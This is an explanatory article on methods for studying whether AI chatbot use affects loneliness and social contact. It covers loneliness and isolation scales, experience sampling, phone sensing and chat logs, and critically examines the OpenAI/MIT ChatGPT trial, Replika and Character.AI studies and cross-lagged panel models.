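# Measuring how AI use affects loneliness and social life: questionnaires, experience sampling, phone sensing and usage logs

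## What is being measured, and four ways to measure it

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Companion chatbots such as Replika give users a character to talk to, while general assistants such as ChatGPT mostly help with practical tasks, like drafting an email or planning a meal. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether using either kind changes how lonely people feel and how much they see one another. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide, and linked it to stroke, heart disease and early death.

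Chatbot use could help and harm a person's social life at the same time. Someone who talks to a companion every evening may feel less lonely but also stop ringing friends. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two possible ways that practical use might matter too: an assistant may save time that people then spend with others, or people may use it for things they would otherwise have asked somebody about, such as getting a recipe from ChatGPT instead of ringing their father. Losing time or exchanges with other people because of AI use is called displacement.

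These ideas are hard to test because no single instrument captures all the evidence. Only the person knows how lonely they feel, their phone holds traces of where they went and whom they called, and the AI company holds their conversations with the chatbot.

Exposure is how much and in what way a person uses AI, and the outcomes are loneliness and contact with other people. A study can measure exposure well and the outcomes badly, or the reverse. Random error in measuring exposure usually makes a real link look weaker than it is, so a study with poor usage data may miss a link that exists.

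### Loneliness, isolation and time with other people

WHO defines loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have. Because loneliness depends partly on what a person wants, two people with the same social contact can differ in how lonely they are.

Social isolation is a lack of contact and relationships, which an outsider could in principle count. *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection*, a review of research on dementia, distinguishes isolation from living alone, since a person can live alone and have frequent, supportive contact. Time spent socialising is the number of hours a person spends with others, or the number of people they meet, in a given day or week. It can change quickly while the person's network of relationships stays the same. A student with nine close friends who shuts herself away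 for a fortnight to finish a thesis is not isolated in the usual sense, but her time with other people has fallen sharply.

Social isolation and loneliness don't always occur together. *Gender Differences in Objective and Subjective Social Isolation and Self-Reported Hypertension*, a paper on older adults, sets out four combinations: people may lack contact and feel distant from family and friends, lack contact but feel close, have plenty of contact but feel distant, or have neither problem. *How do social networks, perception of social isolation, and loneliness affect depressive symptoms among Japanese adults?* cites only weak to moderate correlations between isolation and loneliness. So a finding that a chatbot makes people less lonely doesn't show whether they see their friends more, less or just as often.

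### The UCLA and Lubben scales

Most of the evidence on loneliness comes from a few questionnaires. In *Research on the measurement of loneliness*, a review for the British government, Alma Economics (2025) found 50 studies that tracked changes in individual loneliness during a programme or activity. Of these, 21 used the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale, far more than used any other scale.

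Version 3 of the scale has 20 questions, which SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* reprints in full. Eleven describe loneliness and nine describe its opposite. People answer from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers then reverse the scores on the nine positive questions by subtracting each answer from 5, so someone who "always" feels close to people scores 1 on that question. None of the 20 contains the word "lonely", which is useful because people tend to play down their loneliness when a question names it, according to experts Alma Economics interviewed.

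The eight-item form works the same way. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave it to 981 people in a four-week trial of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

Researchers often measure isolation with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends. Brandeis University's *Lubben Social Network Scale* gives the original wording.

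| Scale | Sample items | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 20 items | "How often do you feel left out?" / "How often do you feel close to people?" (reversed) | 1 never, 2 rarely, 3 sometimes, 4 always | Average from 1 to 4, or sum from 20 to 80; higher is lonelier |
| UCLA, 8 items | "I lack companionship" / "I can find companionship when I want it" (reversed) | 1 never, 2 rarely, 3 sometimes, 4 often | Average from 1 to 4; higher is lonelier |
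| Lubben, 6 items | Number of relatives seen or heard from at least monthly / number of friends close enough to call on for help | Six bands of headcount, from 0 (nobody) to 5 (at least nine people) | Sum from 0 to 30; higher is better connected |

A Lubben total below 12 indicates a high risk of isolation under the University of Miami scoring guide. Only two of the six questions concern contact, while the other four are about having people to confide in or call on for help. Someone who doubles the evenings they spend with the same two friends gets the same score, so the scale is a poor measure of time spent socialising.

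Researchers also alter the scales and relabel them. Fang and colleagues changed the Lubben contact questions from "at least once a month" to "since last week", averaged the answers instead of adding them up, and called the result socialization. Zhao and colleagues list the Lubben scale under social support. The UCLA scale also has more than one list of items. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, used 20 statements, all negative, such as "I feel starved for company". Average scores from that list and from Version 3 are not comparable, even though papers using either one would report "the 20-item UCLA scale".

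Studies usually report effects on such scales in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much scores vary between people. At the start of the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness averaged 2.22 with an SD of 0.77, so an effect of 0.10 SD is 0.077 points. On the eight-item form, moving one answer by one step shifts a person's average by 0.125 points. An effect of 0.10 SD would therefore result if about six people in ten changed a single answer from, say, "sometimes" to "rarely" and no other answers changed. Effects of this size are small for any one person, and a little error can easily obscure them.

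### Four methods

Retrospective questionnaires, which ask people to look back over a period or describe how they feel in general, are the cheapest and most common method. They can measure exposure as well as outcomes. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users of Character.AI, a service with chatbot characters, how long per day they had spent chatting with them, on average, over the past week. Few people can calculate that average from memory, so they estimate it from whatever comes to mind. If their estimates err systematically in one direction, the result is recall bias.

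Reports of feelings are open to the same problem. The UCLA questions don't specify a period, and experts consulted by Alma Economics said that without one, recent or especially memorable events can influence the answers. Setting a period helps, but asking about "yesterday" gives a vivid picture that can change a lot from day to day, while asking about "the past year" evens out short-term changes but is harder to answer from memory.

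Experience sampling relies less on memory. Researchers send short questions once or several times a day, about the present moment or the same day. Zhao and colleagues, for example, had participants fill in eleven daily surveys on their mood, the number of people they had interacted with and the time they had spent socialising and working. Repeated answers can show a single bad day that would be lost in a monthly questionnaire. But the prompts interrupt people, who sometimes skip them. They may do so most often when they are out with friends or too miserable to answer, in which case the missing answers are not a random sample. Each survey must also be short, so it often has one question in place of a full scale of twenty.

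Passive sensing records behavior without asking people questions or relying on their memory. An app on a student's phone might log the phone's location every few minutes, the number and length of calls, and how often the screen is unlocked. A researcher can use these data to estimate how many days the student stayed at home. But the location data look much the same whether the student is alone in a café or with four friends, and a call record looks the same for a quarrel and a comforting chat. Passive sensing also can't measure loneliness directly. To infer it, researchers have to fit a statistical model to people's own answers about how lonely they are, so any error in those answers affects the model too.

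Usage logs are records of what a person did on an AI service. Fang and colleagues gave participants ChatGPT accounts and used the recorded messages to work out daily use. Logs are a far better measure of exposure than memory, but researchers still have to estimate time spent reading or thinking, and the logs miss conversations with other companies' chatbots. Logs also don't directly measure a person's life away from the screen, since someone who writes "I'm seeing my sister tonight" may not go.

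### Reliability, validity and sensitivity to change

A reliable measure gives consistent results. One check is internal consistency, or how strongly the answers to different items correlate. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as those correlations get stronger. Another check is test–retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Daniel Russell (1996), in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, found good results on both, with alphas from 0.89 to 0.94 across students, nurses, teachers and the elderly, and a correlation of 0.73 over a year.

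Validity, unlike reliability, is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Russell found that scores correlated with other loneliness scales and with how adequate people's relationships were, which supports the scale's validity. The same analysis showed that whether a question is worded positively or negatively affects answers independently of loneliness, which is another reason not to swap an all-negative list for a mixed one. A highly reliable measure can still be invalid for a particular purpose. For example, the six Lubben items have an internal reliability of 0.83, according to Brandeis University, but they don't measure how many hours someone spent with friends last week.

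Asking people directly about an effect has its own validity problem. Guingrich and Graziano asked Replika users how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social interactions and relationships. Users who saw more human qualities in it rated its influence more positively, but their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health showed no such link. The direct question seems to have measured users' beliefs about the chatbot's effect rather than the effect itself.

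Scales used to study AI use must also be responsive, meaning able to detect a change when one happens. A strong correlation over a year is reassuring if the aim is to rank people by loneliness, but it does not show that the scale would register a small improvement over two weeks. Alma Economics found that the main scales have detected changes in experiments, but found no research comparing how well they do so. One large British study of link workers recorded better wellbeing but no change in loneliness, and it remained unclear whether loneliness had stayed the same or the questions were too insensitive to detect a change.

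### Differences between people and changes within one person

Suppose a study compares different people and finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. Chatbots may make people lonely, but it may equally be that lonely people turn to chatbots, or that something else, such as moving to a new city, leads to both loneliness and heavy chatbot use.

A within-person comparison measures each person against their own usual level. Researchers split a person's use on a given day into their average over the whole study and that day's departure from the average. They do the same for loneliness, then check whether the departures in use and loneliness move together.

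The two comparisons can give opposite results without contradicting each other. For example, Ana might chat for 10 minutes a day and have an average loneliness score of 1.8, while Ben chats for 60 minutes and averages 2.6. Between these two people, more use goes with more loneliness. But if each of them scores 0.1 lower than usual on days when they chat for 20 minutes longer than usual, more use goes with less loneliness within each person. A researcher with one questionnaire per person would see only the first pattern, and could not use it to predict how Ben's loneliness would change if he chatted less.

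Comparing people with themselves over time controls for everything about them that stays constant, like personality or living arrangements. Things that change can still distort the results. For example, a break-up can make someone lonelier and lead them to use a chatbot in the same week. Checking whether today's use predicts tomorrow's loneliness helps establish which came first, but a third factor can still cause both.

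Random assignment deals with this more thoroughly. If chance decides who uses a chatbot, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day of either Replika or word games for three weeks, and found no significant difference in loneliness. But randomisation protects only the comparison that was randomised. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different topics, but participants chose how long to chat beyond a five-minute minimum, so the trial's comparison of heavy and light users is still between self-selected groups.

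An experiment's design also affects whom its results apply to. Giving a chatbot to people who don't use one shows how it affects beginners. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers can study established users by taking the technology away for a while, which is called a deactivation experiment.

### What goes into an observed change

Even in a randomised trial, the change in a person's score is not simply the effect of AI. A rough model is:

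observed change = true change + recall error + reactivity + demand + noise

True change here is the part that the treatment causes, and recall error is the part that comes from misremembering the past. Reactivity is a change caused by being measured. A person who has to report every evening how many people they met may start to arrange more meetings, or may become more aware of being lonely. Reactivity can also affect exposure. Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their trial to ask for access to people's chats, because people might have written differently if they had known that researchers would read them.

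A demand effect arises when participants guess what the study expects and adjust their answers or behaviour to fit. Alma Economics describes a common form, in which people give answers that reflect well on a programme they want to support. Demand effects are hard to remove from a trial of giving up AI, because participants know they are giving it up. Zhao and colleagues had their control group abstain too, for one day, partly to reduce this problem.

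Noise is everything else that varies from one occasion to the next: a bad night's sleep, a hasty click.

Here is the model with invented numbers for a trial in which one group gives up AI and the other keeps using it. Negative values mean less loneliness. We assume that recall error is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we compare them, and that the groups are large enough for noise to average out.

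| Part of the change, in SD | Gives up AI | Keeps AI |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.10 | 0 |
| Reactivity | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Demand | −0.05 | 0 |
| Observed change | −0.30 | −0.15 |

A researcher who looked only at the people who gave up AI would report a fall of 0.30, three times the true effect. Subtracting the change in the control group reduces the estimate to a fall of 0.15, because the reactivity shared by both groups cancels out. The estimate is still 50% larger than the true effect because the demand effect occurred in only one group. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

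A bigger sample does reduce noise. With 300 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two averages by about 0.08 SD (the square root of 2/300). If the analysis also uses each person's starting score, and those scores correlate at 0.73 with the later ones as in Russell's data, the figure drops to about 0.06 SD. An effect of 0.10 SD is then only just detectable. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, which 155 people completed, a difference in loneliness scores would have needed to be around 0.3 SD to be distinguishable from chance. Their null result therefore rules out a large effect of three weeks with Replika, but not one of 0.10 SD.

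Reactivity cancels out only if it is equal in both groups, and it may not be. Daily questions about meeting people could have a larger effect on someone who has just lost their chatbot and has an empty half-hour to fill. If reactivity were −0.20 in that group and −0.15 in the other, the extra −0.05 would be included in the estimate. Recall error can also differ between groups, if people who went two weeks without AI remember that time as more sociable than it was. Differential attrition, when more people drop out of one group than the other, can also make the groups less comparable. If the loneliest members of one group stop answering, its average loneliness falls even though nobody has become less lonely.

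## The OpenAI and MIT trial: weekly questionnaires combined with logged use

In their four-week trial of ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues measured use with OpenAI's logs and outcomes with questionnaires. Seven of the eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and the other four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Someone having a miserable week may overstate both their loneliness and the time they spent on a chatbot, so a study that relied on self-reports for both could find a link where none existed. Logs avoid this error because they don't depend on the user's own estimate of use.

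### Nine versions of one daily task

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Participants had to use GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive voice that the researchers called engaging.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of conversation. Some could choose any topic. Others received a daily prompt about their own lives, such as what they felt grateful for, and the rest received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combined with the three modes, this made nine groups, each with about 109 people by the end of the trial.

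Participants rated their mood daily and filled in longer questionnaires weekly. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence roughly means needing the chatbot for comfort and missing it when it isn't there. Problematic use covers compulsive use and loss of control.

| Outcome | Measure | Range | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA scale, 8 items | 1 to 4 | Start, then weekly |
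| Socialising | Lubben scale, 6 items | 0 to 5 | Start, then weekly |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 9 items | 1 to 5 | Start, then weekly |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | 1 to 5 | Start, then weekly |
| Mood | Short question | – | Daily, after use |

Higher scores are worse on every scale except socialising. The mood question comes closest to experience sampling, but an answer given after a session reflects both the session's effect and the person's day so far. For the main results, Fang and colleagues compared people's scale scores at week 4, adjusting for their scores at the start.

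### From message records to minutes

The participants' accounts held more than 300,000 messages. OpenAI's companion report on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gives a total of 31,857 conversations. Each person averaged a little over one conversation and about 11 messages per day.

Time spent is harder to measure from logs than the number of messages, because researchers have to decide which gaps between messages count as use. Suppose someone sends messages at 8:00, 8:01, 8:03, 8:40 and 8:42. If every gap counts, the person used the chatbot for 42 minutes. If gaps longer than five minutes don't count, the total is 5 minutes. Neither figure involves recall error, but the first is more than eight times the second.

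The problem also differs between text and voice. A recording can capture the time spent in a spoken conversation, but much of the time in a text conversation is spent reading silently. Ten minutes of speech may also contain a different amount of conversation than ten minutes of typing. Logged minutes are therefore better for comparing two people who type than for comparing someone who types with someone who speaks.

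The researchers estimated that participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required five, and that even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. If everyone had met the requirement, at most about 6% of participants could have averaged ten minutes or more, because a larger share would have pushed the overall average above 5.32. So either heavy use was rare or many people fell short of the minimum. In both cases, "heavier use" in this trial mostly means a few extra minutes a day, far less than the hours some people spend with a companion chatbot.

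### What the revised analysis found

Fang, Liu and colleagues published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* in March 2025 and revised it that October, changing the main analysis and the headline finding. In the revision, they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation made a detectable difference to loneliness or socialising.

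In the one borderline result, personal conversations were associated with lower emotional dependence (coefficient −0.09, standard error 0.044, p = 0.05). They were also associated with lower problematic use. If personal conversations had no effect on emotional dependence, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty. But comparing two modes and two kinds of conversation with a reference group on four outcomes takes 16 tests. If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 56%. It is reasonable to treat the finding as a lead for another trial.

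When the researchers analysed the conversations, they found that both the chatbot and the people behaved differently across the conditions. The null result on the questionnaires therefore doesn't seem to come from conditions that were too alike.

The modes could still have had small effects on loneliness. About 327 people remained in each of the three modes. If loneliness scores at the start and end correlate at 0.73, as they did over a year in Russell's data, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.15 SD between two modes. On the eight-item loneliness form, that is 0.12 points, slightly less than the change if everyone in one group moved one answer by one step. The trial makes a large difference between voice and text unlikely, but it could easily have missed a difference of 0.05 SD.

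The revised version also reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This result drew more attention than the first. The companion report by Phang and colleagues describes the same pattern among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, who showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less socialising.

People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. This result is weaker than it looks because all of these measures come from questionnaires about the same chatbot, and someone who reports liking its company on one will probably answer similarly on the next. The link between use and outcomes doesn't have this problem, because the trial measured use from logs.

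### How the March version differed

The March analysis adjusted for how long each person had used the chatbot, but the main model in October did not. In the adjusted analysis, people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, though this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversation. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence.

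Newspapers covered these findings in the spring of 2025, and some online copies of the paper are still the March version. When a source claims that voice mode reduces loneliness, it helps to check which version the claim comes from.

Adjusting for how long participants chatted can undo the randomisation, even though it seems to make the comparison between voice and text fairer. Participants chose how long to chat after they had been assigned to voice or text, and the mode may have influenced that choice.

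In an invented example, 100 people use text and 100 use voice, and all start with a loneliness score of 2.0. During the month, half of each group go through something bad, like a break-up, and end at 3.0, while the others stay at 2.0. Using text or voice has no effect on anyone's loneliness. But people having a bad month chat for longer, and voice makes everybody more inclined to chat.

| | Text | Voice |
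|---|---|---|
| Long chats: people having a bad month / others | 30 / 10 | 42 / 18 |
| Average final loneliness, long chats | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| Short chats: people having a bad month / others | 20 / 40 | 8 / 32 |
| Average final loneliness, short chats | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Average final loneliness, everyone | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The bottom row correctly shows that voice and text are equally good. But voice looks better among people with long chats, and better still among people with short ones. A researcher who adjusted for use would conclude that voice reduces loneliness and that the benefit fades with heavy use. The March version reported much the same.

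The illusion arises because people in the two groups tend to have long chats for different reasons. People need a fairly strong reason to keep typing, so most of those who have long text chats are having a bad month. With voice, more people chat for a long time just because they enjoy it, and they lower the average loneliness score. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't help, because everyone in the example started with the same score.

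The March result for voice could still be real. Voice might reduce loneliness directly and also increase use, with the two effects cancelling out in the simple comparison. But to separate these effects, a researcher would have to know everything that affects both use and loneliness during the month, which isn't possible in practice. The simple comparison in the October version doesn't require this knowledge, so it deserves more weight.

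### Why heavier users did worse

The link between heavier use and worse outcomes remained after the revision, but it still comes from comparing self-selected groups. The March text nonetheless included the causal claim that long daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". OpenAI was more careful in its own summary of the research, describing the correlations as "not causal".

The link between heavy use and loneliness could also arise because lonely people chat more. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for each person's starting score, which strongly predicted the final score (the coefficient for loneliness was 0.877 in the March analysis). If heavy users had only started out lonelier, and the questionnaire measured loneliness perfectly, the adjustment would have removed the link.

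No questionnaire measures loneliness that accurately. Two people might both score 2.5 at the start, even though one of them is usually at 2.8 and filled in the form on a good day. The adjustment treats them as equally lonely. But the one who is usually at 2.8 is more likely to use the chatbot a lot, and more likely to have a high score four weeks later, even if the chatbot has no effect. Across hundreds of people, such errors leave some of the original difference in place.

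Losing a job in week 2 could also make someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot, and their starting score wouldn't reflect the job loss. More accurate logs wouldn't help, because they would only measure the person's chatbot use more precisely.

Chatbot use could still be part of the cause, but it is very unlikely to work by taking up time. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day on the task, or about 37 minutes a week, and losing 37 minutes of company would rarely change how many relatives and friends a person hears from. If such light use does reduce socialising, it more likely replaces particular exchanges, such as a phone call in which someone would have talked about their day.

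The cleanest way to test how the amount of use affects loneliness is to randomise it. Researchers could ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty, then compare the two groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instruction. Many would ignore it, which would make the effect look smaller, but the groups would still be alike at the outset. Researchers could then use the logs to measure how much actual use differed between the groups, which would be a better use of the logs than treating them as a substitute for random assignment.

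### The missing group without a chatbot

On average, participants' loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots caused either change, for instance by comforting people while taking the place of their friends.

Several ordinary explanations are possible. People may volunteer for a study about chatbots when they feel unusually lonely, then return to their normal level. The trial may have started in a sociable month and ended in a quieter one. Answering weekly questions about friends may also have changed how participants behaved or answered.

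Both averages could also have fallen without any change in people's lives if participants grew tired of the forms and drifted towards the low end of each answer scale. Six of the eight UCLA items describe loneliness, so lower answers mostly reduce the loneliness score, while lower answers on the Lubben scale reduce the socialising score. There is no evidence that this happened, but an untreated group filling in the same forms would have shown it if it had. The MIT Media Lab also warned that self-reported answers in the research might not capture what users really feel.

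The lack of a group without a chatbot also limits the null result. Comparing voice with text can show whether one is worse than the other, but not whether both are harmful. If GPT-4o had made all nine groups lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount, the tests between conditions would have found no difference. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika was much smaller, but its word-game group allowed it to test whether using a chatbot changes loneliness at all.

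People in a group with no chatbot would have known they were missing the interesting part of the study, and some might have dropped out or used ChatGPT anyway. A daily task of similar length, like the word games, reduces dropout, and browser or account logs can at least measure the ChatGPT use.

### Dropout and the five-minute minimum

Of the people recruited, 61% did not complete the trial. Those who finished were willing to do a daily task and fill in forms for four weeks, and they may differ from the average ChatGPT user in conscientiousness, spare time or need for the money.

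Dropout can also skew the average changes. If people who started socialising more during the month were too busy to continue the study, average socialising could fall among those who stayed even if it was steady among everyone who had signed up.

Differential attrition could bias the comparisons between conditions. Suppose 61% of one group dropped out, and those people would have scored 0.2 SD higher on loneliness at the end than those who stayed. The whole group's average would then be about 0.12 SD higher than the observed average. If dropout in another group were unrelated to loneliness, the comparison between the two would be off by about 0.12 SD, close to the smallest real difference the trial could reliably detect. Similar dropout rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, since people in each group could still leave for different reasons.

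The five-minute daily minimum ensured that most participants got some exposure to their assigned condition, but it also made using the chatbot a chore. Talking to ChatGPT about gratitude because a study requires it is different from opening it at midnight because you can't sleep. People worry about the second kind of use, which required daily sessions can't reproduce.

The minimum also removes the lightest users. Nobody was assigned to zero minutes and few people went above ten, so the trial covers a narrow range of exposure, and extrapolating from five minutes to two hours would be guesswork. Participants' total exposure could have been higher than the logs suggest if they used other chatbots.

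The results about voice and text apply to GPT-4o as OpenAI configured it for the trial. Newer models have since replaced it, and there is little reason to assume the results hold for a later model that has a more natural voice or retains more information about its users.

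## Following users for a year with surveys and donated chats

The ChatGPT trial lasted four weeks, and most of its participants chatted for little longer than the researchers required. People who turn to a chatbot for company may keep using it for years, and if they lose friends as a result, that could take months to show. Two research teams have tried to detect such slow changes by repeatedly surveying the same people, who chose for themselves how to use chatbots, over about a year.

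### Four surveys, four months apart

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes since the previous survey, which included asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking companionship. They answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same months and completed a broader measure of social connection. They also reported events such as a break-up, a move or becoming a parent.

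Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 people completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. The other 704, about a third, answered only once or twice. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents reported some social use of chatbots. Most people therefore had no social use to track between surveys, and the evidence about its effects comes largely from a minority.

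### Which came first

One survey could show that lonelier people use chatbots more, but not why. Repeated surveys also record the order of events. For example, two invented people, Carla and Dan, rate their isolation from 1 to 7 and report how many days a month they talk to a chatbot for company.

| | January | May | September | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's isolation | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
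| Carla's days of use | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Dan's isolation | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Dan's days of use | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Over the year, Carla and Dan both averaged 3 for isolation and 6 days of use. But Carla's isolation rose before her chatbot use did, and Dan's rose afterwards. Carla's year fits the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, while Dan's fits the idea that chatbots make people lonelier.

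Researchers often look for these patterns with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. The model starts by giving each person their own usual level of isolation and of use, which are the "random intercepts". After that, only departures from the usual level count. In simplified form:

isolation now = usual isolation + a × (last survey's departure in isolation) + b × (last survey's departure in use) + noise

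use now = usual use + c × (last survey's departure in use) + d × (last survey's departure in isolation) + noise

The terms with a and c account for periods of loneliness or heavy chatbot use that last from one survey to the next. If b is positive, people tend to become lonelier than usual after a period of unusually heavy use, even after accounting for how lonely they already were. If d is positive, they tend to use chatbots more than usual after an unusually lonely period. Both can be true at once, since software estimates all four numbers together from everyone's answers.

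An older version of the model compares everyone with the group average instead of with their own usual level. This can bias the results because loneliness is partly a stable trait, as *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, notes. Suppose a woman who is always lonely and always a heavy user fills in one survey on a good day. The older model counts part of her return to normal as an effect of the chatbot, much as adjusting for a single starting score could in the ChatGPT trial. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* discusses this kind of bias. Giving each person a usual level avoids it by comparing people with themselves, which accounts even for stable differences that nobody measured, according to *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*.

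The newer model needs at least three surveys, and even then, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out, it can't account for a third factor that varies over time. Gradually worsening depression could lead someone to chat more in spring and feel more isolated by late summer, and their answers would look just like Dan's.

### Emotional isolation and social connection

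Using the single question about emotional isolation, Folk and Dunn found links in both directions. People whose isolation had increased tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose chatbot use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*) that the effects were small and about the same size in each direction.

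With the broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. So the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image, which chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change. This may be right, but Hedrih reports that people tended to feel less connected four months after a break-up. The scale could therefore detect at least a large change within the study's time frame, though it could have missed a smaller one.

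Alternatively, the true effects on the two measures may be equally small, and only one estimate happened to reach statistical significance. Testing two outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. A longer follow-up would help distinguish between these explanations, because if Dunn's account is right, people who remain heavy users should eventually start to feel less connected too.

Break-ups, which could plausibly increase both loneliness and chatbot use, didn't predict more chatbot use. But no list of life events is complete, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. Folk also cautioned 404 Media against calling the pattern a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could explain it.

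The paths connect answers that people gave four months apart, so a bad mood on the day of one survey can't by itself create a link between use and later isolation.

### A year on Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, researchers recruited 1,182 Character.AI users through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. About 12 months later, 439 of them (37%) completed a second survey. The researchers could not contact about 60% of the original group because they were no longer active on Prolific. Of the 480 or so who remained, more than 90% completed the second survey.

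Still, people who had started with higher wellbeing or more intensive chatbot use were less likely to return, so it is risky to compare the averages from the two surveys directly. Average life satisfaction, for instance, was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone at the start and 4.41 among the returners a year later, but some of that gap probably reflects who came back.

The outcome was wellbeing, measured as the average of answers to six questions on life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support from others and belonging. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean more loneliness.

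The researchers measured three aspects of chatbot use. The first was intensity, which combined time per day, the number of chatbots a person confided in, and attitudes such as whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. The second was companionship, which the researchers identified from the words people used to describe their relationship with the chatbots. The third was self-disclosure, or how comfortable people felt telling chatbots personal things.

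People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (coefficient 0.42), and more intensive use at follow-up went with lower wellbeing (−0.08), after adjustment for wellbeing at the start. Multiplying the two coefficients gives −0.03, so by this route someone who began one SD above average in intensity would score about 0.03 SD lower in wellbeing a year later. The corresponding figures for companionship and self-disclosure were both −0.02. When users instead rated directly how much they used Character.AI for companionship, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.103).

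### Did chatbots displace people?

In the second survey, participants also reported how much time per day, on average, they had spent with other people in person over the past week. The researchers used the answers to test whether chatbot use lowers wellbeing by reducing in-person contact.

| Chatbot use at follow-up | Link with time in person | Link of time in person with wellbeing | Path through contact | Remaining link with wellbeing |
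|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The path through contact is the product of the two columns before it. All three paths were statistically significant, but none of the remaining links were. The abstract of *Living with AI Companions* describes the links with wellbeing as "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction".

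The coefficients don't support "mainly". When the researchers added contact to the model, the link between intensity and wellbeing weakened from −0.08 to −0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The path through contact was −0.024 before rounding, so contact accounts for a bit under 30% of the total link. Its shares of the links for companionship and self-disclosure are about the same. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots at follow-up, the remaining link for intensity was −0.11 and clearly significant.

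It's also doubtful whether the 30% represents displacement. Contact, later use and later wellbeing all come from the same survey, so their order is an assumption. People may have chatted more and then seen less of their friends, but the numbers could look the same if they became depressed during the year, withdrew from their friends and then turned to Character.AI.

The first survey also didn't include the question about contact. Displacement means that contact fell, which a single measurement can't show. Someone who has always spent half an hour a day with other people gives the same answer as someone who has dropped from three hours to half an hour. The model for contact also doesn't adjust for wellbeing at the start, so people who were already unhappy could account for part of the link between heavy use and little contact.

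Answers that people give in one sitting also share errors. On a bad day, a person may remember the past week as emptier than it was, overestimate their time on the chatbot and rate their life as worse. Suppose that mood on the day has a correlation of 0.3 with reported contact and −0.3 with reported chatbot use. Mood alone would then produce a correlation of 0.3 × −0.3 = −0.09 between the two reports, even if actual contact and chatbot use were unrelated. That is more than half the size of the −0.17 in the table. If mood also had a correlation of 0.3 with reported wellbeing, it would add 0.09 to the correlation between contact and wellbeing. Two of the six wellbeing questions are about support and belonging, so people with more company should score somewhat higher almost by definition.

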